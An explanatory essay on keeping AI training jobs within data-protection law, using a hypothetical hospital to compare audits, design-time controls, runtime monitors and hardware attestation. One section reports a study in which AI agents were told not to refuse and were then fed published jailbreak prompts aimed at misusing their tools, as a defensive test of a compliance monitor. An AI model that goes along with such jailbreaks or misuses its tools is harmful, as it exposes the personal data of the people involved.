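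Fines under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) can reach the higher figure, with a maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, for breaking its basic principles or its rules on transfers abroad. But each member state decides whether public authorities can be fined, so a publicly run hospital may face no fine. People also don't always weigh the risk of a penalty before they act. An engineer might switch on overflow capacity without thinking about residency.

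The case for records is strongest for rules that need human judgement, but those are also the rules for which auditors can check the fewest events. Break-glass access avoids this problem because emergencies are rare and the system marks each one, so reviewers can read every entry.

### Whether the evidence comes too late

An audit that finds the scans in Virginia cannot undo the transfer. Deterrence and compensation partly answer this objection. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a person who suffers material or non-material damage from an infringement can claim compensation from the controller or from the company that processed the data on its behalf. Either can escape liability by proving that it was not in any way responsible, so a good log can help the hospital as well as the patient. Compensation works tolerably for a lost job or a higher insurance premium, but it cannot make a patient's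 diagnosis private again.

The more promising reply is to shorten the delay. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them in operation and to suspend use when they have reason to think that a system presents a risk. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe commercial software that continuously collects records from AI systems, protects the records with hashes and sorts them into evidence for the Act's articles on logs. Most of the researchers work for the company behind the software, but they are clear that recording what a program does neither enforces a policy nor stops unwanted behaviour, and that something else has to act on the record.

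How much quick detection helps depends on how fast the harm accumulates. Suppose the misdirected job sends 10,000 scans to Virginia at 100 a minute. An auditor who reads the log the next morning finds that all of them have gone. An alarm that cuts the connection after five minutes keeps 9,500 from being sent, and from then on it blocks transfers much as a run-time check would. It comes too late for the first 500 patients, though, and requiring proof before the first scan left would have protected them.

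Alarms can be this fast only for conditions that software can recognise, such as the region a machine is in. A reviewer may need weeks to establish whether the hospital used the scans for research or for a commercial product, however quickly the log entries arrive.

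## The case for controls fixed when the system is designed

The first 500 patients would also have been safe if the hospital's machines had not been connected to Virginia. Advocates of design-time controls like this kind of protection because it doesn't depend on a correct decision on a busy night.

A control fixed at design time also has fewer parts that can break. If a network route is never built, for example, no service has to keep running to block it. Suppose a runtime check for the hospital needs five services: the consent register, the attestation verifier, the decision point, the key server and a list of revoked permits. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all five are available together about 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵). For the remaining 44 or so hours a year, the system would block lawful work if it fails closed, or let work run unchecked if it fails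 open.

Similar reasoning underlies the principle of least privilege, which gives each person and program only the access that its task requires. *RuleKeeper*, by Ferreira, Brito and colleagues, describes a hypothetical bus-booking site, Webus, whose newsletter form has a security flaw. An attacker who types a database command into the email field can make the newsletter code return passengers' names and credit card numbers. If that code used a database account that could reach only the newsletter table, the command would fail, however badly the form was written. The hospital could likewise limit the training job's account to the scans of one study.

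Some rules are also very hard to check except in the design. The GDPR requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need, and Basin, Hublet and colleagues point out in *Mechanizing Privacy by Design* (2025) that software cannot enforce this by observing individual runs of a program. A gate can detect that the training job reads patients' dates of birth, but not whether the model would be just as good without them. Someone has to work that out, perhaps by training the model with and without the dates, and then decide what to include.

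### Design duties in European law

Article 25 of the GDPR requires "data protection by design and by default". Organisations must build safeguards into their systems and set defaults that limit processing to the data needed for each purpose. Basin and colleagues note that the law offers little guidance on concrete solutions. For the hospital, complying might mean removing names from the scans before they leave the archive and opening a cloud account that works only in Frankfurt and Dublin.

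Article 25 applies both when an organisation chooses how to process data and during the processing itself, so advocates of runtime checks can cite it too.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a pure design-time control. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to establish whether it meets the Act's requirements. This duty takes effect when the other postponed high-risk rules do. Experts can examine one design far more carefully than they could examine thousands of jobs, and their review covers every job the design later runs, as long as the design stays the same.

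However, the experts may work for the company that wants the approval. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a page in its online guide to the Act, providers assess their own systems for most of the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment. Biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the official technical standards and chooses to assess itself. Medical devices and other regulated products follow the procedure in their own sector's law, with the AI Act's requirements added. The EU's Digital Omnibus puts the AI Office in charge of any compulsory outside assessment of the systems that office supervises. Notified bodies carry out these assessments at the provider's expense.

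Even a rigorous assessment would do little to establish whether the hospital's four conditions are met. The Act's requirements cover matters such as risk management, training data, record-keeping and accuracy, but not the country where a job runs or the foreign authorities an operator answers to. An assessment is most useful for the fourth condition, because it gives the hospital a specific version of the model to approve.

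### Comparing the declaration with the code

Reviewers can miss a great deal in a large program, and software can help them. Ferreira and colleagues built one such tool, RuleKeeper, for web applications written in JavaScript. The developer first writes a manifest, a structured list of the personal data the site holds, the purposes it serves and the data that each purpose may use. The manifest also links each operation, such as "subscribe to newsletter", to a purpose and a web address, and links each item of data to a database column.

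Before launch, RuleKeeper examines the code without running it, a technique called static analysis. It maps how each statement depends on earlier ones, finds the function that responds to each web address, and lists the database columns that the function reads or writes. It then compares this list with the manifest and reports any operation that handles personal data without a declaration, uses data for an undeclared purpose, or uses more data than the declared purpose allows.

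Suppose Webus starts sending promotional codes to newsletter subscribers who have taken at least ten trips. The newsletter function now reads the ticket history, which the manifest allows only for managing tickets. The comparison can catch this before any customer's history reaches marketing.

Ferreira and colleagues tested the analysis on three applications, including a prototype they built with a Portuguese clinical laboratory. It found 57 of the 61 links between a web address and the data behind it, and each of the four it missed could have hidden a violation. It failed entirely on a fourth application, a task manager called Habitica, because that program sets up its web addresses only when it runs. Habitica was also by far the largest program tested, with about 28,000 lines of server code compared with about 1,100 for the next largest. RuleKeeper also checks at run time, partly because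 of these limits.

Code can match its manifest and still be unlawful. In a usability test, Ferreira and colleagues planted a violation in the laboratory's code, an operation that used data collected for another purpose, and asked ten computer science students to fix it. All ten succeeded, in about seven minutes on average, by changing the manifest to permit the extra use. Ferreira and colleagues reasonably see this as a gain in transparency, since the site's consent notice comes from the manifest and patients would learn of the new use. But a hospital could also edit its manifest to permit an unlawful use of its scans, and only a person who knows the law would object.

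### Generating the safeguard from the design

The ETH Zurich group goes further and has a tool, νActionGUI, write the safeguard. Designers describe the data, the purposes and the conditions for each use. The tool then generates code that asks users for consent, tracks the purpose for which the program is acting, and blocks access that the rules forbid. Programmers write the rest. In *Model-driven Privacy*, Krstić, Nguyen and Basin (2024) report that they built a conference management system this way and had to write only 16% of the Python version by hand.

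Basin and colleagues tested the tool in a graduate course on security engineering. Sixty students implemented the privacy requirements of an event platform twice, once by hand and once with the tool. One requirement let the platform use a person's subscriptions to recommend events only if that person had attended fewer than three. With the tool, the students took 33% less time and wrote one-eighth as much code, and their applications were on average 64% less prone to privacy violations. The students achieved this despite having less experience with this way of working than with ordinary programming.

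The result is probably better evidence about avoiding careless mistakes than about securing a hospital. The researchers tested their own tool with students on one small application. Each student also met the same requirements twice. A second attempt is usually easier, but the paper doesn't report which version came first. The reduction was 64%, so over a third of the problem remained.

The generated safeguard operates at run time. In one of the paper's examples, a programmer writes a function that displays a user's profile and requests the user's email address and subscriptions. The rules allow access to the email address for this purpose if the user has consented, but not to the subscriptions, so the function receives a restricted default value in their place. A single system can therefore combine a design-time control with a runtime check, with people setting the rules in advance and the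 generated code applying them to every access.

This arrangement also makes the rules easier to change, because the tool regenerates the checks, while a programmer who wrote them by hand might have to find and alter each one. But Krstić and colleagues assume that the designers state the rules correctly and that the programmers mean well. If either group were malicious, they write, the system would need trusted hardware to ensure that the correct version of the enforcement code runs. The hospital would need the same assurance about a data centre operator it didn't trust, and the design documents can't provide it.

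### Change after approval

The main weakness of design-time controls is that a system can easily change slightly in the months after experts approve it. For example, the developers of Webus start adding each passenger's name to the table of bus schedules to prevent overbooking. They check the function for buying tickets, which they have changed, and find nothing wrong. Nobody checks the function that displays schedules to visitors, because its code hasn't changed, but it now displays the passengers' names as well.

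According to the RuleKeeper paper, the static analysis must run again whenever the application or the manifest changes. This is quick for a small program, and the slowest of the three analysed took about ten minutes. Repeating a review by human experts takes far longer.

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when such changes amount to a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, and the amended version of *Article 43* keeps that duty. In the preamble, the European Commission's *Recital 128* gives as examples a new operating system or software architecture that may affect compliance, and it treats a system with a new intended purpose as a new system. Systems that keep learning after launch do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and had assessed in advance. This exemption is sensible, because a new assessment after every small adjustment would be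 unworkable, but it relies on the provider having predicted the changes well.

Assessors may never see many of the changes that matter to the hospital. In the TechTarget article, Macrae warns that a vendor may be able to update a model or change its safeguards without involving the customer. The hospital can guard against this by keeping its own copy of the approved model and refusing any file with a different fingerprint.

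In Macrae's other example, which is harder to spot, an AI system runs entirely in the right country while its prompts, responses and debugging records go to a monitoring service abroad. If the hospital's training job crashed in Frankfurt, the error report might carry part of a patient's file to another country, even though every training machine was where the experts had approved it. A region lock that covered only the training machines would not prevent this. The designers, and anyone who later replaces the log pipeline, have to treat it as another way for data to leave the country.

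### How the job reaches Virginia

In March, the hospital's experts approve a design in which the training job runs only in Frankfurt and Dublin. They choose those two regions in the job's settings but add no rule that forbids others. In May, an engineer turns on overflow capacity for the hospital's appointment website, but the setting applies to the whole cloud account. In June, Frankfurt and Dublin are full, and the scheduler starts the training job in Virginia.

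The design was correct when the experts approved it. The training code, the model and the purpose are still the same, so the change would probably not count as a substantial modification under the AI Act, and nobody had a reason to call the experts back.

A hard deny rule blocks the account from starting machines or copying data outside the chosen regions, and no other setting can override it. Such a rule would have kept the job waiting in June even with overflow turned on. The appointment website would also have lost its overflow capacity, unless the hospital had given it a separate account. This is a small drawback for a rule that works without any information about the patients, the model or the job.

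However, the rule covers only the hospital's own account. If the hospital bought training as a finished service, the supplier could move the job to its own machines in Virginia without sending a request through that account. The hospital would then depend on the supplier's settings and on its contract with the supplier, as Microsoft's customers do with flex routing.

Someone with enough authority can also remove a deny rule. The hospital can reserve that power for a security team that doesn't run training jobs, and require two people to agree to any change. Software could also check before each job that the rule is still in force and block the job if it isn't, which would be a modest form of runtime proof.

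## Can a machine decide whether consent and purpose rules are met?

A program can check that a deny rule is still in force by reading one setting. The hospital's first condition, that the patients consented to research use of their scans, depends on more facts: whose scan it is, what the job is for, and what that patient has agreed to and since withdrawn. Once people have recorded these facts correctly, a machine can apply the rule reliably and quickly enough to block a use. It can't determine whether the patient felt free to refuse, or whether a job labelled "research" is really research.

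### What a monitor can stop

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. One example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It switches to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on it halts the program if it tries to send a message.

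Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if each run keeps or breaks the rule independently of other runs, every breach shows up after a finite number of steps, and nothing later can undo the breach. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. The consent condition is one, because using a scan without consent is a breach at that moment, and consent given the next day doesn't undo it.

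A monitor that observes only the actual run can't check rules about what an output reveals. Suppose the hospital publishes the accuracy of its finished model, and someone asks whether the figure reveals anything about one patient. Answering that requires comparing the actual run with one that never took place, in which her scan was left out. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading. That ban stops a program from mailing out the file, but it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file.

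Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick. A monitor can enforce a ban on logging in within three minutes of a failed attempt, because it can refuse the login. It can't enforce a rule that the system must answer every request within three minutes, because the violation occurs when the deadline passes, and a monitor can't stop time from passing.

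### The consent rule over five events

Researchers at ETH Zurich write privacy rules in metric first-order temporal logic, a formal language that can refer to particular people and data and to the order and timing of events. Basin and colleagues express the consent rule like this:

□ ∀u, d, p: (Use(d, p) ∧ PersonalData(d, u)) → (¬RevokeConsent(u, p) S GiveConsent(u, p))

Here u is a person, d a piece of data and p a purpose. The box □ means "at all times", ∀ means "for all", ∧ "and", → "implies" and ¬ "not". S stands for "since", so A S B is true if B happened at some point and A has been true ever since. The formula means that whenever a program uses data about a person for a purpose, that person has consented to the purpose and has not revoked the consent since.

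One patient's week at the hospital could produce this history:

| Event | What the rule finds | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: she consents to research | Nothing to check | Records the consent |
| Tuesday: the training job requests her scan for research | Consent on Monday, no revocation since | Allows the use |
| Wednesday: another job requests it for product development | No consent for this purpose | Blocks the use |
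| Thursday: she revokes her consent to research | Nothing to check | Records the revocation |
| Friday: the training job requests her scan again | Consent on Monday, but a revocation since | Blocks the use |

If she consented again on Saturday, the job could use her scan on Sunday. Blocking the job on Friday does not undo the use of her scan on Tuesday, and the model keeps whatever it learned from the scan that day.

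How soon a revocation of consent takes effect depends on how often the job requests permission to use the data. Training usually goes through the same data several times. If the job reports a single use when it starts, a revocation halfway through has no effect until the next job. If it requests permission again on every pass, the monitor can leave a patient's scan out of the next pass after she revokes consent.

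The formula is also too permissive for the hospital, because its consent event names a person and a purpose but no particular data. A patient who agreed to research on her scans would also count as having agreed to research on her blood tests. An earlier version in *Enforcing the GDPR* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2023) ties each consent to a single item of data, and the hospital would need something similar.

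The formula alone would let a monitor satisfy the consent rule either by blocking a use of data or by writing a new consent into the history. Basin and colleagues point out that forcing the system to log consent whenever it processes data would satisfy the formula but defeat the principle of free consent. They therefore pair the formula with a list of the monitor's powers. The monitor may suppress a use, but it may only observe consents, revocations and the link between data and people. If a regulator published the formula without this list, a system could forge consents and still pass every check.

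### A deadline that requires action

The second rule from Basin and colleagues is that data must be gone within 30 days of a deletion request:

□ ∀u: DeleteReq(u) → ◇[0, 2592000] ∀d: (PersonalData(d, u) → Delete(d))

The diamond ◇ with an interval means "at some moment within this many seconds", and 2,592,000 seconds are 30 days. A monitor that can only block actions can't enforce this rule, for the same reason that it can't make a system answer requests on time. To enforce it, a monitor must be able to delete data itself, and to do so unprompted, because the system may be idle when the deadline arrives.

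The Zurich group and colleagues in Copenhagen have built two tools that do this. Hublet, Lima and colleagues introduced the method in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024). Their later tool, EnfGuard, described in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025), is faster and also handles rules that involve counts and sums. Each tool first checks whether the monitor's powers are enough to enforce the formula. No algorithm can decide this for every formula, so the tools accept only formulas of certain recognisable shapes and may reject some that a monitor could enforce.

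Even this simple rule departs from the law in several places. The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay" and within a month. A system that always waited until the last second would satisfy the formula but probably violate the law, and *Enforcing the GDPR* suggests that immediate deletion is closest to the law's spirit. A month is also not always 30 days, since a request that arrives on February 1 is usually due 28 days later.

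The more serious gap is that the formula requires deletion only when someone requests it. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent can itself create a duty to delete if the organisation has no other legal basis for keeping the data. The patient who revoked her consent on Thursday never asked for deletion, so the deletion rule would not apply to her. The hospital may well have another legal basis for keeping her scan in her medical file, but that basis may not cover the research team's copy.

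### Evidence from web applications

Hublet, Basin and Krstić moved three web applications (a microblog, a conference management system and a health record manager) into an environment called WebTTC+. WebTTC+ attaches a unique tag to everything a user types in and carries the tags over to whatever the program computes from that input. When the application tries to output a result for some purpose, the decision point looks up the consents associated with the tags and can block the output.

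The system enforces six groups of GDPR provisions: use according to consent and purpose, and the rights to access, correct and erase data and to restrict or object to its processing. All three applications kept their original functions, and privacy-specific code made up less than a tenth of each.

Basin and colleagues later summarised the added delay as at most 10 milliseconds. In the original paper, that figure covers only the computation inside WebTTC+. The system spent 70% to 90% of its running time waiting for the decision point. Ordinary requests took up to 75 milliseconds in total, which is still quick enough for a website.

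WebTTC+ would suit the hospital's training job less well. It counts data as used when the data influences an output, so a training job could read every scan and be checked only when it came to release the model. By then the model would carry every patient's tags, and one revocation could block its release. A single deletion request could likewise erase the model, unless the hospital had written code to retrain it. Checking each scan before the job reads it avoids these problems.

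*Making Web Applications GDPR Compliant* (2025), an outside comparison, was less favourable. Kalinowski, Klein and colleagues tested WebTTC+ alongside RuleKeeper, which compares a program with its declared purposes, and Fontus, which attaches permitted purposes and recipients to data in Java programs. With a legal expert, they listed 16 GDPR requirements that software could plausibly enforce, excluding any that depend heavily on legal judgement or on how an organisation works. They then wrote the same small blog application for each framework and checked whether each requirement was claimed, implemented and enforced.

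| Framework | Requirements it enforced | Added response time |
|---|---|---|
| RuleKeeper | Purpose limitation, data minimisation, lawful basis, and confidentiality through access control | 65% with 500 simultaneous users |
| Fontus | Purpose limitation, lawful basis | 1,335% with 500 simultaneous users |
| WebTTC+ | Lawful basis, consent handling, transparency, correction, data portability | Up to 518% with one user; crashed with several |

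The figures for 500 users apply only when everyone has consented. Together, the three frameworks enforced eight of the 16 requirements, one of them only partly. WebTTC+ erased data on request, but Kalinowski and colleagues did not give it full marks for erasure because it does not cover cases in which the law requires deletion without a request. They had to contact the developers of all three frameworks to get the software running, and conclude that none is ready for deployment. Two of the four researchers had helped build Fontus, though the results show no obvious favouritism.

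The most important finding for the hospital is that WebTTC+ failed purpose limitation. It checks whether a person has consented to a purpose, but it doesn't record the purpose for which the application collected each item. In normal use, its browser extension applies every consent to all the fields of a form, so someone who agrees to marketing while entering an email address and a list of interests has agreed to the use of both for marketing. The developers acknowledged this limitation.

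### An AI agent under attack

A programmer can label each operation in a web application in advance, but an AI agent chooses its operations as it runs and receives its instructions in ordinary language, so software has to work out what data each step contains. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) presents C-Trace, a monitor for such agents. C-Trace intercepts every message and tool call, labels the categories of data in it, and applies four rules, on consent, purpose, data minimisation and erasure. It can allow a step, remove the excess data or block the step.

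C-Trace never infers consent from what a user says. In the paper's example, a customer writes that she agreed to marketing yesterday and asks the agent to sign her up. The agent tries to send the email, but the shop's consent register has no entry, so the monitor blocks the email.

Kahani and colleagues tested the monitor on four agents, for a shop, an airline, medical records and bank onboarding. Each agent faced 400 attack dialogues, 100 for each of the four rules. Half of the dialogues for each rule were machine-written variations on a few basic requests. The other half opened with a real jailbreak prompt from published collections and then named the tool to misuse. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and the researchers told them not to refuse anything, so that the model's own refusals would not make the monitor look more effective. Each agent also handled 100 lawful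 requests, half of which looked suspicious.

When the labels were exact, no violation got through and the monitor blocked no lawful request. This mainly confirms that the rules do what their designers intended, since a monitor with perfect labels detects every violation by construction. The tests with damaged labels are more informative. The researchers randomly removed data categories from the monitor's view to see what it would miss, and randomly added false ones to see what it would block by mistake. These are the worst results among the four agents:

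| Share of labels affected | Consent violations missed | Violations missed, worst rule | Lawful requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 28% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 53% | 60% | 54% |

Microsoft's Presidio, a tool that recognises personal data in text, did much worse on consent even without such noise, letting nearly all the violations through. It checks one message at a time and keeps no history of who has agreed to what. The comparison is strong evidence that a consent check needs such a history. The rules take about two millionths of a second per event to run.

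The test leaves out mislabelled purposes and revoked consent, both of which the hospital would care about. Its noise affected only the data categories, so the perfect score on the purpose rule doesn't show how well the rule works when purposes are mislabelled. The consent rule, as printed, requires only that the person consented at some earlier point. It has no clause about revocation, so in the five-event history it would let the training job use the scan on Friday.

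The researchers also had a language model judge a sample of violations using only the text of the GDPR. Its results matched those of their test in 88% of cases overall, but in only 71% of those about consent. The researchers attribute the lower figure to ambiguity about when an action requires consent. The judge was the same small model that ran the agents, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that somebody has to choose a reading of the law before the monitor can apply one.

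### Translating the regulation

DAPRECO is the most ambitious attempt to write the GDPR as logic. Its creators say its 966 formulas cover most of the regulation. In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) used a program to convert all of the formulas into temporal logic, then examined those for seven articles more closely.

Article 7(1) of the GDPR requires an organisation that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it. Legal experts had validated a formula for this rule, but the formula was wrong. It imposed the duty only if the person consented at the moment of processing. If someone consented on Monday and the organisation used their data on Tuesday, the duty did not apply. Adding one operator, "once in the past", fixed the error. The researchers suspect that the experts missed it because the original notation handled time in a complicated way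 and nobody had written down exactly what each term meant.

Specialists in logic make such mistakes too. *Enforcing the GDPR* reports that an earlier formalisation let any user's consent justify using another user's data.

Errors like these are a good argument both for and against formal rules. The conversion into logic exposed the fault in Article 7(1), whereas a vague clause in a written policy can stay vague for years. But a monitor would have applied the faulty version to every job, with a valid record each time. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić had no lawyers on their study, and they conclude that only lawyers and engineers working together can judge whether a system complies.

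*Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2026) describes a language that can express powers and duities as well as permissions. Since October 2025, a public Dutch exchange for data and services, part of a programme managed by the infrastructure ministry, has used eFLINT to check transactions against the programme's own rules and parts of the GDPR. In April 2026 the rules ran to 1,543 lines, and sample cases took between 0.4 and 3.7 seconds.

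For the GDPR, the exchange focuses on purpose limitation. It checks that the organisation responsible for the data and the one processing it have agreed on a lawful purpose. This is useful because many disputes probably start between parties who never settled the purpose, but the exchange checks only what the parties declare.

### Where people still have to decide

Van Binsbergen and colleagues divide deciding whether a rule is met into three tasks. Interpretation determines what the rule means, qualification determines which legal category the facts fall into, and assessment applies the rule to the facts. For the hospital, interpretation might determine whether "research" includes building a model that a company will later sell. Qualification determines whether this particular job is research in that sense, and assessment checks for an unrevoked consent to research. eFLINT automates assessment,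 but interpretation and qualification still require judgement and can end up in court. The researchers infer that no system can prevent every violation by design, and that systems must also be able to detect violations and respond to them.

The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, which is hard to verify from a consent register. A patient who signs because she thinks her treatment depends on it produces the same entry as one who signs willingly. Kalinowski and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in RuleKeeper, whose consent banner has a "Submit" button but no clear way to refuse. The software would store a click on that button as consent and enforce it.

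Consent is also only one of several legal bases for using data, and a program can claim another. WebTTC+ has an instruction for this. In the comparison, it blocked a use until the application declared a legal basis, then allowed it. *Enforcing the GDPR* explains that no machine can check whether such a claim is valid, so the system logs the claim and lets the person whose data is used object later. RuleKeeper accepts the legal basis as text, such as "contract", and doesn't test it either. For the hospital, one line of code could make a use permitted even though consent is missing. A runtime check would be much stronger if the training job could not make that claim itself and a named lawyer had to sign it.

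Determining whether the training job needs patients' dates of birth requires comparing several runs, which Schneider's monitors can't do. RuleKeeper passed the test for data minimisation and C-Trace has a rule for it, but both tools enforce a list, written by a person, of the data that each purpose may use. If the list allows more data than a purpose needs, neither tool will block the excess.

Wrong labels undermine every rule discussed so far. If the archive has filed a scan under the wrong patient, the monitor looks up the wrong person's consent and may allow a use that the actual patient refused. The effect of a missing label depends on the design. RuleKeeper blocks any processing that developers haven't declared, so a forgotten entry causes a fault that somebody will notice. With Fontus and WebTTC+, developers must mark the data and the points of use themselves, and a forgotten mark can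 let data through unchecked. For patient scans, blocking by default is the better choice.

### Sorting the hospital's consent condition

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) offers a test for deciding which rules belong in a runtime check. A rule qualifies if the relevant facts are visible before the action, the rule is precise enough for a machine to apply, people can tolerate the interruption, and a review afterwards would come too late. In Koch's example, a company's purchasing agent may order only from approved suppliers and needs a person's approval for orders above €5,000. Both rules pass, but a requirement that the agent rank suppliers fairly fails because "fair" is too open to interpretation to write as a yes-or-no check. Koch, an independent researcher, presents the criteria as rules of thumb and has not tried the test on a working system.

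The hospital's consent condition turns out to contain several questions, and they come out differently:

| Question | Visible beforehand? | Determinate? | Tolerable to block? | Too late afterwards? | Best place for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has she consented to research and not revoked since? | Yes, in the register | Yes | Yes, the job can skip her scan | Yes | Runtime check |
| Is the scan really hers? | Only the label | Yes | Yes | Yes | Checks when scans enter the archive |
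| Is the job really research? | Only the label and the plan | Partly | Yes, for some days | Yes | A person's approval beforehand, audit afterwards |
| Did she consent freely and with enough information? | No | No | Hard to apply | Often | Design of the consent process, interviews with patients |
| Does the job need all this data? | Not from a single run | No | Hard to apply | Often | Review and trial runs at design time |

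A review after training comes too late for the register question because removing one patient's influence from a finished model usually means retraining it. Whether people can tolerate the block depends on how selective it is. If 20 of 10,000 patients have revoked their consent, a monitor that drops their scans lets the job run on the other 9,980. A monitor that rejects the whole job would hold up the research whenever a patient revoked consent, and staff would soon look for a way around it.

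If the consent register is offline, the right response also depends on how urgent the work is. A training job can wait until the next day, so the check can fail closed and block it. Emergency care that relies on the same register would need break-glass access, which overrides the check.

The runtime check can use an approval of the job's purpose. A research committee could approve one version of the training code for one study, and the monitor could accept the label "research" only from that version. An engineer could no longer access the scans just by typing "research" into a settings file, though the hospital could still sell the finished model.

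The register also has to be current. If a clinic enters revocations once a week, the monitor can keep approving the use of a patient's scans for up to seven days after she withdraws consent. A rule requiring the check would therefore also need a deadline for updating the register.

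## Can a machine prove what it is running and that it meets safety conditions?

The hospital's fourth condition, that the job use only an approved model version and training procedure, looks easier to check than consent because it involves comparing files rather than judging what a patient understood. But the hospital can't look inside the rented machine in Dublin, and the company that runs it could claim to be using the approved version even if it had loaded another. Remote attestation gives the hospital signed evidence from the chip, so it doesn't have to take the company's word. This evidence can establish fairly well which software a machine started with, but it reveals much less about whether that software is safe.

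### From start-up to the decryption key

Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft guide from NIST, describe a prototype that runs an encrypted AI model on sample health data. A machine gets the key to the model only after it passes attestation. The prototype answers queries and doesn't train models, but the hospital could guard its scans in the same way. For the machine in Dublin, the exchange would go like this:

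1. **Measure.** As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, beginning with the firmware and ending with the training program. It chains the hashes together in a protected register, as in the audit log, so a change to any piece changes the final value.
2. **Challenge.** The hospital's verifier sends a random number that it will never use again, called a nonce. Without it, the operator could replay evidence from last month, when the machine still ran the approved software.
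3. **Sign.** The machine creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside its trusted execution environment. The processor then signs the register's value, the nonce and the public key. Its signing key traces back to a secret that the manufacturer fused into the chip.
4. **Compare.** The verifier checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, confirms the nonce, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
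5. **Release.** If everything matches, the key server encrypts the key to the scans with the machine's public key and sends it. If anything differs, it sends nothing.

Without the public key in step 3, the operator could use a compliant machine to pass the test and then send the scans' key to a different one.

According to Bartock and colleagues, the release policy can require a specific approved version of the model, up-to-date firmware and verified hardware. Suppose the hospital has approved version 3.2 of its starting model and an engineer loads version 3.3. The hash differs, so the machine gets no key and the job waits, even if 3.3 is the better model. To withdraw an approval, the hospital deletes the approved hash from its list. Later jobs then can't get the key, but a job that already holds it can continue, so a long training job would have to repeat the exchange at intervals.

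### Why the accelerator needs its own evidence

The prototype's evidence covers an Intel processor, but most of the hospital's training would happen on accelerators, the specialised chips (usually GPUs) that do the heavy arithmetic. An accelerator has its own cores and memory, which the processor's protection does not cover. If only the processor attested, its evidence could be valid even if the decrypted scans went to an accelerator with altered firmware or crossed the connection between the two chips in readable form.

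*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how to combine evidence from the processor and the accelerator. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has its own chip identity and measures its own firmware. A start-up program on the processor can collect the accelerator's evidence, and the two chips can encrypt the traffic between them. The hospital then receives both sets of evidence together, and its key server should refuse a machine that supplies only one.

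It is less clear how far this extends to jobs that use many accelerators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) states that confidential computing on accelerators does not yet support such jobs, but it relies on an older source, which added that Nvidia had suggested its next generation of chips would support them. The hospital would have to ask its supplier what the machines in Dublin can do.

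### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), passing these checks is evidence that a machine started up with approved software and that its trusted execution environment is real, which is a narrower finding than it may sound.

The proof covers only what the machine loaded at launch. If the operating system has a flaw, an attacker could replace the training program an hour later, and the register would still hold the value recorded at launch. Designers reduce this risk by leaving out everything the job doesn't need, such as tools for logging in remotely or installing new software.

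The measurement must also cover everything that affects the job. Gloria Z reports that when the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design for private AI, it heavily emphasized important settings that the measurement missed. In the hospital's job, one such setting is the address to which it sends error reports. If the measurement omits that address, two jobs with identical fingerprints could send their reports to different places, one to Frankfurt and the other to another continent. The model file usually loads after the operating system, so the start-up program has to hash it and add the result to the evidence.

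A fingerprint identifies software but doesn't describe what it does. If the approved training program contains a mistake that copies scans to a public folder, every machine that runs it will still match the list of approved fingerprints. The hospital's reviewers can look for such mistakes in the source code, but the machine measures the compiled program, so they also need to know that it was compiled from the source they reviewed. A reproducible build lets them check this, because anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file. Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is not yet the norm.

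The evidence can also cover the scans if the program fingerprints them, but this is harder when many accelerators share the work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an open problem, since only some of the accelerators in a large job handle the input data.

### Five safety conditions

A regulator who asks for proof that a workload is safe could have several conditions in mind, and a machine can supply much better evidence for some than for others.

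| Condition | Possible evidence at run time | Readiness | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses an approved model version | Signed hashes of the model and program | Commercial attestation exists; a regulator's version needs more work | Whether the version deserved approval |
| It stays under a limit on computing | The provider's records, or counters in the chip | Records now; tamper-resistant counters need research | Work done on other machines |
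| It is answering queries, not training | Patterns in power, network traffic and chip use | Usable with cooperative customers | Disguised training |
| Its model passed a safety evaluation | A signed test result tied to the model's hash | Research designs | Whether the test was a good one |
| It behaves harmlessly | None directly; signed evidence that filters are in place | Filters only | The condition itself |

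Ansari rates attestation of AI workloads on accelerators as needing research and development, which seems at odds with a working NIST prototype. This is mainly because Ansari considers a regulator or treaty body whose opponent may be a state that holds the chips. Ansari rates evidence based on existing commercial products as "near-term". The hospital mostly needs protection from a careless or curious cloud company, so the existing technology is a reasonable start for proving that its approved model version is running.

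### Estimating the amount of computing

Limits on computing matter most for the largest AI models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to verify the figures developers report.

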